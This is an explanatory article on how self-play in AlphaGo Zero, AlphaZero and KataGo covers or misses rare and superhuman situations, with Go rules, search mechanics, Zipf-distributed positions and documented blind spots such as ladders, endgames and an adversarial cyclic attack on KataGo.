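# Self-play and self-generated data as coverage of superhuman situations

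## What it means for training to cover a situation

In self-play, an artificial intelligence (AI) system trains by playing a game against copies or earlier versions of itself and learning from the results. The games are a form of self-generated data, which is any training material that a system produces for itself, including problems, solutions and proofs. Self-play became famous through board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used it to surpass the best human players at chess, shogi and Go.

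Researchers care about self-play outside games because it might let a system train itself on situations that no human has met. In all machine learning, training corrects a system's behaviour only in the situations it presents, and the system's behaviour elsewhere is a by-product of those corrections. People can only record situations that people get into. A system more capable than any person will eventually get into others, where it has no example of good conduct to copy.

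### Occurring, and occurring often enough

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. This rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. The training distribution is the set of situations the system meets in training and how often it meets each one. The superhuman regime consists of the situations that arise only when a system acts more capably than any human, so no human record of them exists. Coverage is the extent to which a system meets in training the situations it later meets in use, and meets them often enough to learn them.

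The part about frequency follows from how reinforcement learning works. A system acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy toward the actions that earned more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this with dynamic programming, an older way of solving the same problems that recalculates the value of every action in every possible situation on each pass. Reinforcement learning updates only the situation and action at hand, so a situation that the policy never enters gets no update of its own. Updating this selectively makes enormous problems tractable, but the mathematical guarantees of reinforcement learning, where it has them, hold only if the system explores enough of the possible situations and actions.

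No Go program could train on every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and any training run reaches only a tiny fraction of them. Programs can handle positions they haven't trained on because neural networks generalise, meaning that a correction in one position also changes the network's output in similar ones. So it makes more sense to ask whether training covers a *kind* of situation than whether it covers a single position. Training may fail to cover a kind because it never occurs, or because it occurs so rarely that billions of other examples outweigh its effect on the network.

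If a kind of position occurs with frequency p, a training run of N positions will contain N × p examples of it on average. Suppose a run has a billion positions. A kind that occurs once in a hundred million positions will appear about ten times, while one that occurs once in ten billion has an expected count of 0.1 and will most likely never appear. Ten examples may be enough if the right response resembles what works in neighbouring positions, but they will probably be far too few if it is the opposite of what usually works.

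The usual measurements can also miss thin coverage. Average-case performance is measured by adding up the loss in each situation, weighted by how often the situation comes up. Worst-case performance is the result in the situation, or against the opponent, that suits the system least. A fault that appears in one game in a million barely changes the average, even if it loses the system that game. But an opponent who knows about the fault can steer every game toward it, so how often a situation comes up in use depends on who else is playing. Wang and colleagues treat it as an open question whether gains in average-case performance lead to worst-case robustness by themselves. If they do, making systems more capable would be enough to make them safe against such opponents.

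### The case for self-generated experience

Imitation helps little in the superhuman regime. A policy trained to copy expert games learns which moves experts choose in the positions they reach. More records from the same experts will not provide positions beyond those, or the right moves in them. Self-play seems to provide both. As the policy improves, so does its opponent, and the games move into positions that only stronger players reach. The rules determine who won, so the system gets feedback on its moves without any person having to understand them.

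David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious recent case for extending this beyond games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearly exhausted as a source of improvement, and that imitation alone "likely cannot" carry AI past people across many important tasks. Existing human data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. The data that replaces it has to improve as the learner improves, because a learner soon outgrows any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data. The central step for coverage is therefore to make the training distribution change along with the policy.

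Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The generated proofs took the program outside the range of the proofs it started from.

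Silver and Sutton also want to change where the reward comes from. Language-model training often relies on people who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. They propose instead a "grounded" reward, which the environment supplies, such as a student's exam results, a patient's resting heart rate, or a measured level of carbon dioxide. Users would still set the goals and report whether they were satisfied, and the system would adjust its mix of signals in response.

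The self-play systems of the 2010s mastered closed problems with exact rules and a clear score, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this success did not carry over to open-ended reality. They propose that agents learn in reality, from one long stream of experience that continues throughout the agent's life. Such an agent could notice broken hardware or a sudden change in society and adapt, where a fixed system would carry on as before. The idea is attractive for coverage because the gap between training and use closes if training never stops. It helps most with changes that leave time to learn, and much less where the first mistake does serious harm, since the agent learns about the situation by getting it wrong. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that correcting rewards by trial and error comes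 with no guarantee.

Both have since acted on these views, and they have drifted apart. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an interview from the same month, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel and self-taught systems to a renewable one. He also argued that a language model released into a society that believes the earth is flat, with no way to interact with the world, would go on believing in a flat earth however much it improved its own code. The example works against pure imitation, but it is weaker against the language models that companies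 now train partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The 2025 essay cites this kind of training as early evidence for its position.

Sutton has become more sceptical of data generated by programs. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview with Sutton and Khurram Javed, cofounders of the company Oak Lab, Sutton calls the laboratories' turn to synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed's reason is that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Sutton's reason is that the world is immense compared with any program that generates data, so "any simulation of it is microscopic"; no such program will supply the contents of other people's minds, or the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors. One of the interviewers objected that some self-driving cars learn mainly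 in simulation and then drive well. Javed replied that engineers had presumably repaired mismatches between the simulation and the road several times, and that agents ought to build and correct their own simulators from experience.

This is in some tension with at least one description of Silver's project. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin's announcement of the venture firm Sequoia's investment, describes an agent that uses no human examples and learns "in a world built to teach it". That is an investor's phrase and may only loosely fit the actual plans. But if Sutton is right, such an agent's training covers the built world, and covers the real one only as far as the builders modeled it accurately. Rawat similarly concludes that the field's successes so far depend on accurate simulators.

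The opposing worry is that a system may generate unlimited experience and still miss important situations. Its own choices determine which situations it meets, so playing more games won't correct a weakness that those games never expose.

Go is a good place to test that worry because Sutton's complaint about simulation does not apply there. As he says in the Sequoia interview, people know exactly how each move changes the position in games and in formal mathematics. A Go simulator is therefore exact, and any gaps that self-play leaves in a program's coverage of Go can't be blamed on an inaccurate model of the world. Wang and colleagues also point out that a program in self-play always faces an opponent that is trying to win, so it should already have found any easy exploit and learned to resist it. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, and it lost to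 an attack built around a ring of connected stones.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Black goes first. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board.

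To survive, a group needs liberties that the opponent cannot fill. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. One eye is not enough, because the opponent can fill all the liberties outside and then capture the group by playing inside the eye. Two separate eyes are enough, because a stone played in either one would have no liberties of its own, while the group would still have a liberty in the other. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can always make them, and dead if it cannot make them and can neither escape nor capture the stones around it. A dead group may stay on the board until the end of the game.

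The diagram shows the bottom left corner of a board, with X for Black, O for White and dots for empty points.

```
O O O O .
X X X X O
. . . X O
```

Black's five stones enclose three empty points along the edge, and White has filled every liberty outside. Suppose White's surrounding stones are safe. If Black now plays on the middle point, the space splits into two eyes and the group lives. If White plays there first, Black can't make two eyes, and White can capture all five stones at any time. A program playing Black that wrongly rated the group as safe would play elsewhere and lose the five stones. The same mistake about a group that winds across half the board would lose the game.

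In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of the rules for computers. Each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point in a region that borders only their stones, and White usually gets a few extra points for moving second. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, uncaptured dead stones stay on the board, where they score for their owner and prevent the opponent from scoring the empty points in the region around them. A program that passes before capturing them can therefore lose a game it was winning.

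When two Go players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, usually two to nine. The number of these handicap stones Black needs for an even game also measures the gap in skill.

Go programs combine their policy with search. Before each move, the program examines positions that could follow, and its network estimates which moves are promising and how likely a win is from each position. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they studied plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search. With 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans, and with ten million it is far beyond them. A reported win against a Go program is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many visits the program had.

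## How AlphaZero generates its own training games

KataGo learned by a method that DeepMind developed first for Go alone and then for other games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented the Go program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

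Both programs start with a network whose adjustable values are random, so their first games are random too. Their designers gave them the rules and the shape of the board, but no human games. Each program then repeats a loop in which the network guides a search, the search chooses the moves in games the program plays against itself, and the network trains on the record of those games.

### From a position to a move

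The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for every move, which in Go means each of the 361 points on the board and the pass. The other is a value between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player about to move, where +1 is a win and −1 is a loss. The same network plays both sides.

A program could simply play the move with the highest probability. AlphaZero instead uses the network inside a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of growth is a simulation, and it corresponds to one visit in the sense used for KataGo above. The simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves that are already in the tree. At every position along the way it takes the move with the highest score:

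score = Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of earlier simulations that followed any move from the same position, n is the number that followed this move, and k is a constant that the designers set. The second term is large for moves with a high probability and few simulations so far. It shrinks as n grows, so the choice depends more and more on Q.

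A simulation ends when it reaches a position outside the tree. The network evaluates that position once, unless the game is already over, in which case the program uses the exact result. The program then updates the average evaluation of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move of its training games, and AlphaZero ran 800. After the simulations, the program converts each move's share of them into a search probability, so a move with 30% of the simulations gets a probability of 0.3.

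### A search of ten simulations

In this example, a position has two sensible moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. For the player choosing the move, every position the search reaches after A has a value of 0, and every position it reaches after B has a value of 0.4. The constant k is 1, and Q is 0 for a move that no simulation has followed yet. In the first simulation both scores are zero, and the search breaks the tie by choosing A, the move with the higher probability.

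| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | B | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.60 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.57 | B | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.55 | A | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.56 | B | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.54 | B | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.529 | B | 3 | 7 |

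The search tries A first only because the network gave it a higher probability. After two simulations, A's bonus has shrunk enough that the search tries B. Because B has the better value, the search then keeps choosing it, except for one return to A. The final search probabilities are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the reverse of the network's probabilities. With 800 simulations and the same values, about 750 would go to B.

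### What the network learns from a finished game

The game ends when both players pass, when one side resigns, or when it reaches a maximum length. The program then scores the final position by the game's rules, using the Tromp-Taylor rules for Go. For each turn, it stores the position, the search probabilities, and the game's result for the player to move.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for one stored position is

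loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with the network's value v. In the second term, π is the search probability of a move and p is the network's probability for it, and the sum runs over all moves. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term penalises large parameters θ, which helps stop the network from memorising its data.

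If the network gave the position in the example a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.9², or 0.81. The second is about 0.95, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network learned to give A 0.3 and B 0.7 without any search. Training adjusts the network slightly to reduce these terms for thousands of positions at once, and the improved network plays the next games.

The two programs differ slightly in how they choose the network that plays the training games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could produce training games. AlphaZero skips this test and updates one network continually, always playing with the latest parameters.

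### Why the search makes a better teacher

The search probabilities improve on the network's own because they account for positions further into the game. A network may give a natural-looking move a high probability even though the opponent has a strong reply. A few simulations reach that reply, the move's average value drops, and later simulations try other moves. Training then transfers some of that look-ahead into the network, which can then give the better move a high probability before any search. The next search starts from better probabilities and values, so it can explore beyond the problems the previous search had to work out.

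In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributes using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. The finished network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, a little below the 2015 program that beat the European champion Fan Hui. With search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185.

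The method also works because its search averages the neural network's values over many positions. The network makes scattered errors, and these tend to cancel in the average, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preliminary AlphaZero paper. Traditional chess programs work out the best play for both sides and judge a move by the value of the single position that play leads to, so one large error can decide the move.

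This argument only applies when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. If it overrates every position of some kind, their average is also too high, so the search favors those positions and the policy learns to favor them too. The results of finished games can correct the value, but only if the program's games reach such positions often enough. The training loop doesn't guarantee that, or that play will converge to perfect play.

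The result of a game also gives the network little information. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, notes that the move probabilities get a detailed target at every turn, while the value gets one independent win or loss per game. If a program loses because it judged a group of stones safe and the opponent captured it, the result doesn't identify that group as the cause, so the network may need many similar defeats before it learns to judge such groups correctly.

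KataGo's network therefore also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, and the winning margin. Wu's intuition, offered without formal evidence, is that the ownership target helps by showing which stones the network misjudged. In his experiments, the extra targets made learning much more efficient. Training the network to predict the opponent's next move also helped slightly in informal tests. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games. In a week, with about 30 graphics processors, it reached strong professional level, or perhaps slightly above human level. Wu estimates that this took a fifth of the self-play computation used by Leela Zero, an earlier public program modelled on AlphaZero.

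### Devices that vary the games

If both sides always played the move with the most simulations, the latest network would tend to repeat the same few games. AlphaZero therefore adds randomness in two places.

The first is the start of the search for each move, when AlphaGo Zero replaces a quarter of the network's probability with random noise, most of which lands on a small share of the legal moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the move draws a fifth of the noise. Its probability in this search becomes 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.051, roughly fifty times as high. The search will now try the move and drop it if the results are bad. Without noise, a move with a very low probability would get almost no simulations, so the resulting training target would also give it a low probability. AlphaZero adds noise in the same way and adjusts it to the typical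 number of legal moves in each game.

The noise helps AlphaZero find a good move only if the move's benefit appears within a single search. The program draws new noise each turn and applies it only to the moves available in the current position, so it does little to help find a plan that needs many odd-looking moves in a row.

As a second device, AlphaGo Zero picks each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, according to the search probabilities. In the example above, it would play A three times in ten, although B looks better. This spreads the games over many openings, including some with small mistakes that the program gets practice at punishing. After move 30, it plays the move with the most simulations. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations from the start, except in a few where its designers added some randomness to avoid duplicate games.

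Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change it strategically, so AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position. This added no new strategic situations, but it stopped the network from learning a pattern in one corner and missing it in another. AlphaZero left out this step because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost training games to save computation. Its designers set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games were still winnable, and they checked this by playing 10% of games to the end. In the other 90%, resignation removed the last stages of one-sided games from the training data.

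KataGo varies the games much more. Wu trained it on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and mixed the sizes within each batch of data. The full-size board made up three eighths of the games at first, then half, and finally two thirds. Small boards are quicker to learn, and patterns from them carry over to larger ones. KataGo also plays with different numbers of compensation points for White and under several versions of the rules, so the network has to learn what a position is worth under each. It varies how games begin, and branches some off from positions partway through a game. These branches give it practice in positions that its own best play would not reach.

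In Wu's experiments, mixing board sizes sped up learning early on but later made play on the full-size board somewhat weaker. Network capacity and the number of training games are both limited, so examples of one kind of position leave less room for others. A designer who wants the strongest average play on the standard board therefore has a reason to limit the variety of training positions.

### What the programs achieved

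The match results below come from the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers. AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Master, which trained first on human games and then by self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program.

| Program | Training time | Training games | Opponent | Result |
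|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | – | AlphaGo Zero, first run | Won 61% |

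The numbers of chess and shogi games come from the preliminary AlphaZero paper, where Silver and colleagues also describe a shorter Go run of 21 million games in 34 hours. Training took so little time because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors at once.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. This is probably because its network picks out the few continuations worth examining.

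Silver and colleagues also tested how broad this strength was by starting chess matches from set openings. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of the openings that people play most often. It also won convincingly from the set used in the 2016 computer championship, many of which favour one side. This is some evidence of broad competence. But AlphaZero had discovered the common human openings on its own and played them frequently in training, and Stockfish was designed to play good chess, not to find its opponent's particular weaknesses.

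The AlphaGo Zero paper compares self-play directly with imitation. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in a large collection of human games from an online server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves, against 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

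The network that was better at predicting expert moves was the weaker player. A program that matches experts more closely also copies their mistakes, and a better move that they would not have chosen is scored as wrong. But the self-play network was better at predicting who would win the professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, according to the paper's table of errors, although a sentence in the main text states the opposite. If the table is right, the network learned something about human positions from self-play that the other network did not learn from human records.

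### Knowledge that people lacked

We can't tell from match scores alone whether a program has found new ideas or just calculates more accurately. The openings provide better evidence, because Go players have studied them for centuries. Standard corner sequences that give both sides a fair result are called joseki. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common joseki during training, then moved on to variations that professionals hadn't known. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a known one that began with an invasion at the 3-3 point, close to the corner. It later found a new variation of that sequence and preferred it. Under the influence of such programs, professionals now often invade at the 3-3 point much earlier in the game than teachers used to advise.

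AlphaGo Zero gave an early sign that a program can become strong through self-play without mastering everything that weaker human players know. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge or a friendly stone. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training, after more sophisticated ideas. A ladder can run the length of the board, and its outcome may depend on one distant stone. A person can follow the repeating pattern to the end, but the network had to learn to judge the result from examples.

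Chess can be used to test whether people can learn from what such a program has found. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. They searched for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, then kept the concepts that a second network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

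Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried new positions built on the same concepts. All four did better in the final round than in the first. The study was small, and it had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the format. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero's choice, which is a good but imperfect guide to the best move. Still, the results suggest that self-play had produced ideas that even very strong players lacked and could partly learn.

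### How far above human play

The Elo ratings exaggerate the gap between these programs and people. Ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions come out unrealistically high, since a new version may be especially good at beating its predecessors. Silver and colleagues therefore included the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation.

A handicap match in July 2026 offers a more direct measure. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two handicap stones in each, and won 2–1 after losing the first. A report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts the stones' value at about 17 points. Shin had five hours of thinking time, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during Shin's turns.

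강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that KataGo played unexpected moves early in the first game and Shin lost heavily. Shin began the second game with a long joseki known in Chinese as "Mi's flying dagger". This sequence settles a large area of the board early, and 羊城晚报 describes it as a way to shrink the space in which KataGo could catch up. KataGo regained ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point the game had seemed lost, but Shin won by 4.5 points.

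The third game was calmer. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin avoided fights, built up territory from the upper side toward the centre, and won by 11.5 points. He protected his head start with ordinary strong Go and did not look for a blind spot in the program. The result surprised many people in the Go world, because KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals and people generally expected that even one win for Shin would be a success.

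In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol recalls losing to a Go program even with two handicap stones, then barely winning when it had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time. The time limit probably mattered, but 20 seconds still allows a lot of search on good hardware. AlphaZero examined about 16,000 Go positions a second on its match machine, so it could examine about 320,000 in that time.

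Judging by three games, KataGo at 20 seconds a move is roughly two stones stronger than the best human player. That makes it superhuman in even games, though the gap is small enough for a person to measure with handicap stones. A gap of this size is consistent with AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over a program that had beaten Lee Sedol, because a player who gains a few points over the course of every game will win nearly all even games, but may still be unable to make up 17 points against careful defence.

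## Which situations self-play visits and which it misses

A match result measures a program's strength in the positions its matches reach. Most of these positions come up when both sides play sensible moves, and self-play produces millions of them. Self-play very rarely produces other kinds of position, and programs stronger than any professional have misjudged several of these.

### How the visit distribution moves

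A policy's visit distribution is how often each position occurs when that policy plays. In self-play, one policy chooses the moves for both sides, so the chance that a game follows a particular line is the product of the probabilities of every move by Black and White. Suppose a line needs eight unusual moves, four from each side, and the policy plays each of them one time in twenty. Even if the other moves were certain, the line would occur about once in 26 billion games. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run had 29 million games. If more training halves the probability of each unusual move, the line becomes 256 times rarer.

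An outside opponent can make this line much more likely. If the opponent plays its four moves on purpose, only the program's four are left to chance, and the line comes up once in 160,000 games.

As a policy improves, new positions enter its games, such as those from the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero discovered after it had learned the human ones. Other positions drop out because both copies of the policy have learned to avoid the moves that lead to them. This is mostly useful, since a strong program gains little from practising positions that follow beginners' blunders. But the policy may also avoid a move for a bad reason, and once it stops playing that move, it gets few game results that could correct the mistake.

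This happened on a small scale in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), Facebook's open-source rebuild of AlphaZero for Go. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. The games became less varied, which could have entrenched the error. The system recovered because it trained on equal numbers of Black and White wins from the stored games.

AlphaZero's built-in methods for adding variety work mainly near the start of a game. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, trained it on Connect Four and counted how many different positions it visited at each depth. The curve of these counts bent sharply downward at the tenth move, when the program stopped picking moves at random.

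Some unevenness comes from the games themselves. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked positions by how often they appeared in AlphaZero's training games of Connect Four and other small board games. Frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank, a pattern called Zipf's law that word frequencies in a language also follow. The millionth most common position therefore occurs about a millionth as often as the most common one.

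Self-play visits a few positions often and many rarely, mostly because games branch. If each turn offers three moves and the players choose at random, the opening position occurs in every game, each of the three positions after it in a third of games, and each of the next nine in a ninth. Neumann and Gros found nearly the same pattern in random play as in trained play. Any policy will therefore have a long tail of rare positions, and training mainly changes which positions are in it.

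### Why rare positions teach so little

Training reduces the network's average loss over all the positions it presents:

average loss = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

If one kind of position makes up a fraction p of the training data, and the network's average loss on that kind is ℓ, then learning it perfectly lowers the total loss by only p × ℓ. When p is tiny, a rule that works elsewhere but is wrong for that kind adds almost nothing to the total loss, so the network can keep it.

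Wu gives an example in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. Some eyes in Go are false, meaning that the opponent can break them up by capturing part of the wall around them. Players can quickly test for this by looking at the four points diagonal to the eye. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false. The test fails for the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself so that two eyes that look false keep the whole group alive.

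Wu says that loop-shaped groups are very rare in training and that the network extrapolates to them from ordinary groups. To judge them correctly, it would have to track how stones connect around the whole loop. A quicker test that uses only a few neighbouring points gives the right answer almost every time. People also find the exception confusing, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

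In Connect Four, where a solver can calculate the true value of every position, Neumann and Gros found that the network's error rose steadily from common positions to rare ones. The rare positions were mostly late ones, which took the solver much less time, so their difficulty can't explain the larger errors. Common positions come early in Connect Four, so the effect of frequency is hard to separate from the effect of the stage of the game. But Neumann and Gros also cite a chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues that changed the frequencies directly. A network trained on positions sampled evenly solved more puzzles than one trained on the same positions sampled as often as they occurred in human games.

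A larger network has more capacity to learn rare cases, but it may not use that capacity for the cases that matter. In Oware, a board game in which players gradually remove the pieces, many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which even a simple search could handle. Neumann and Gros found that beyond a certain size, larger networks evaluated these endings more accurately but openings less accurately, and played worse overall. They suspect that the networks lost what they had learned about openings while fitting the endings, but they haven't established the mechanism.

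### A rare fault and an opponent who looks for it

Suppose, for illustration, that a class of positions occurs in one of every 100,000 self-play games, and a program always loses when it gets into one. A training run of 10 million games would contain about 100 examples. If each such game counts as a loss of 1, the fault adds 0.00001 to the average training loss, which is far too little to notice among the ordinary fluctuations of training.

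Now suppose an opponent can force the class to arise in 97% of games, and the program loses those games. The figure is borrowed from Wang and colleagues, whose cyclic attack beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when KataGo used some search. The program is exactly as good at Go as before, but it now loses 97,000 times as many games to the fault.

In general, if a class has frequency p in training and q in use, and the program does equally badly on it in both, then

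loss from the class in use = (q / p) × loss from the class in training

Training loss is a good guide to results in use when q and p are similar, but it can be a very bad one when an opponent chooses q. The true ratio may be higher than q/p, because an opponent can also pick the worst positions within the class. If p is zero, the training loss contains no information about the class.

The formula also gives the effect of a partial repair. If further training cut the program's failure rate within the class from 100% to 1%, the same opponent would win slightly under 1% of games through this fault. The training loss would fall by less than 0.00001, so a designer watching only the loss could barely distinguish the repaired program from the broken one.

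### Gaps that appeared without an attacker

AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them in about 20 million training games. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, including Shin Jin-seo. In some of those games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, partly because of ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage.

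Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with ladders from a server where Go programs play each other, took the decisive position from each, and tested the network on those positions throughout training. Its error rate went up and down. Searching 6,400 positions per move instead of 1,600 helped, but the network still made mistakes late in training.

Rarity is probably only part of the cause. Tian and colleagues suspect the network's design, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so has no natural way to follow a chase across it. They think the network memorised particular ladders instead. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks on a much larger set, drawn from 1.66 million ladders in an online game collection, and also found that AlphaZero-style programs struggle to recognise ladders fully.

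Endgames allow a stricter test because a solver can work out perfect play in some of them. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 composed problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake loses the game. It also used versions with the contested areas clearly separated, along with easier positions derived from them. The table gives the share of positions in which a strong KataGo network chose a winning move.

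| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Problems with separated areas | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play of the problems | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Many of the positions in the last two rows have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. In full games against the solver, with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept its win from 90.8% of the positions in the third row and from all the winning positions in the fourth.

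More search did not reliably fix the errors. As Husna and Müller raised the limit in steps to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem KataGo never identified the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits it was spending nearly all its search on a losing one. In another it found a winning move with a short search but abandoned it in a longer one. This fits the weakness of averaging described earlier, because the network made the same error across a whole family of positions. It had not learned the relative value of moves in long, narrow corridors, and it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

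These are composed puzzles with the smallest possible margin, and Husna and Müller did not count how often similar endings occur in self-play. The puzzles show that KataGo plays the endgame imperfectly, but they are weaker evidence that this is because self-play rarely visits such positions.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025), by Shih, Wu and colleagues, bears a little more directly on coverage. Their program trained by self-play on 2,946 problems about whether a group lives or dies. It was then tested on problems that depend on *ishinoshita*, a rare technique in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back in the space those stones leave. In one problem, the network gave White a value of 0.99, close to certain victory, in a position that Black wins. Shih and colleagues suggest that the pattern was too uncommon in the training data.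 A long search corrected this error because the problem occupied a small area and the solver could follow it to a proven result.

### One problem, trained for a week

*Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The solver must find the best result for both sides from a position full of large, interlocking fights, where an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. Wu described his attempt on it in a 2019 post for Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo. As far as he knew, every earlier program, including his own, had almost completely failed on the problem. Its shapes are unusual, and its fights are so finely balanced that general knowledge of Go isn't enough to judge them.

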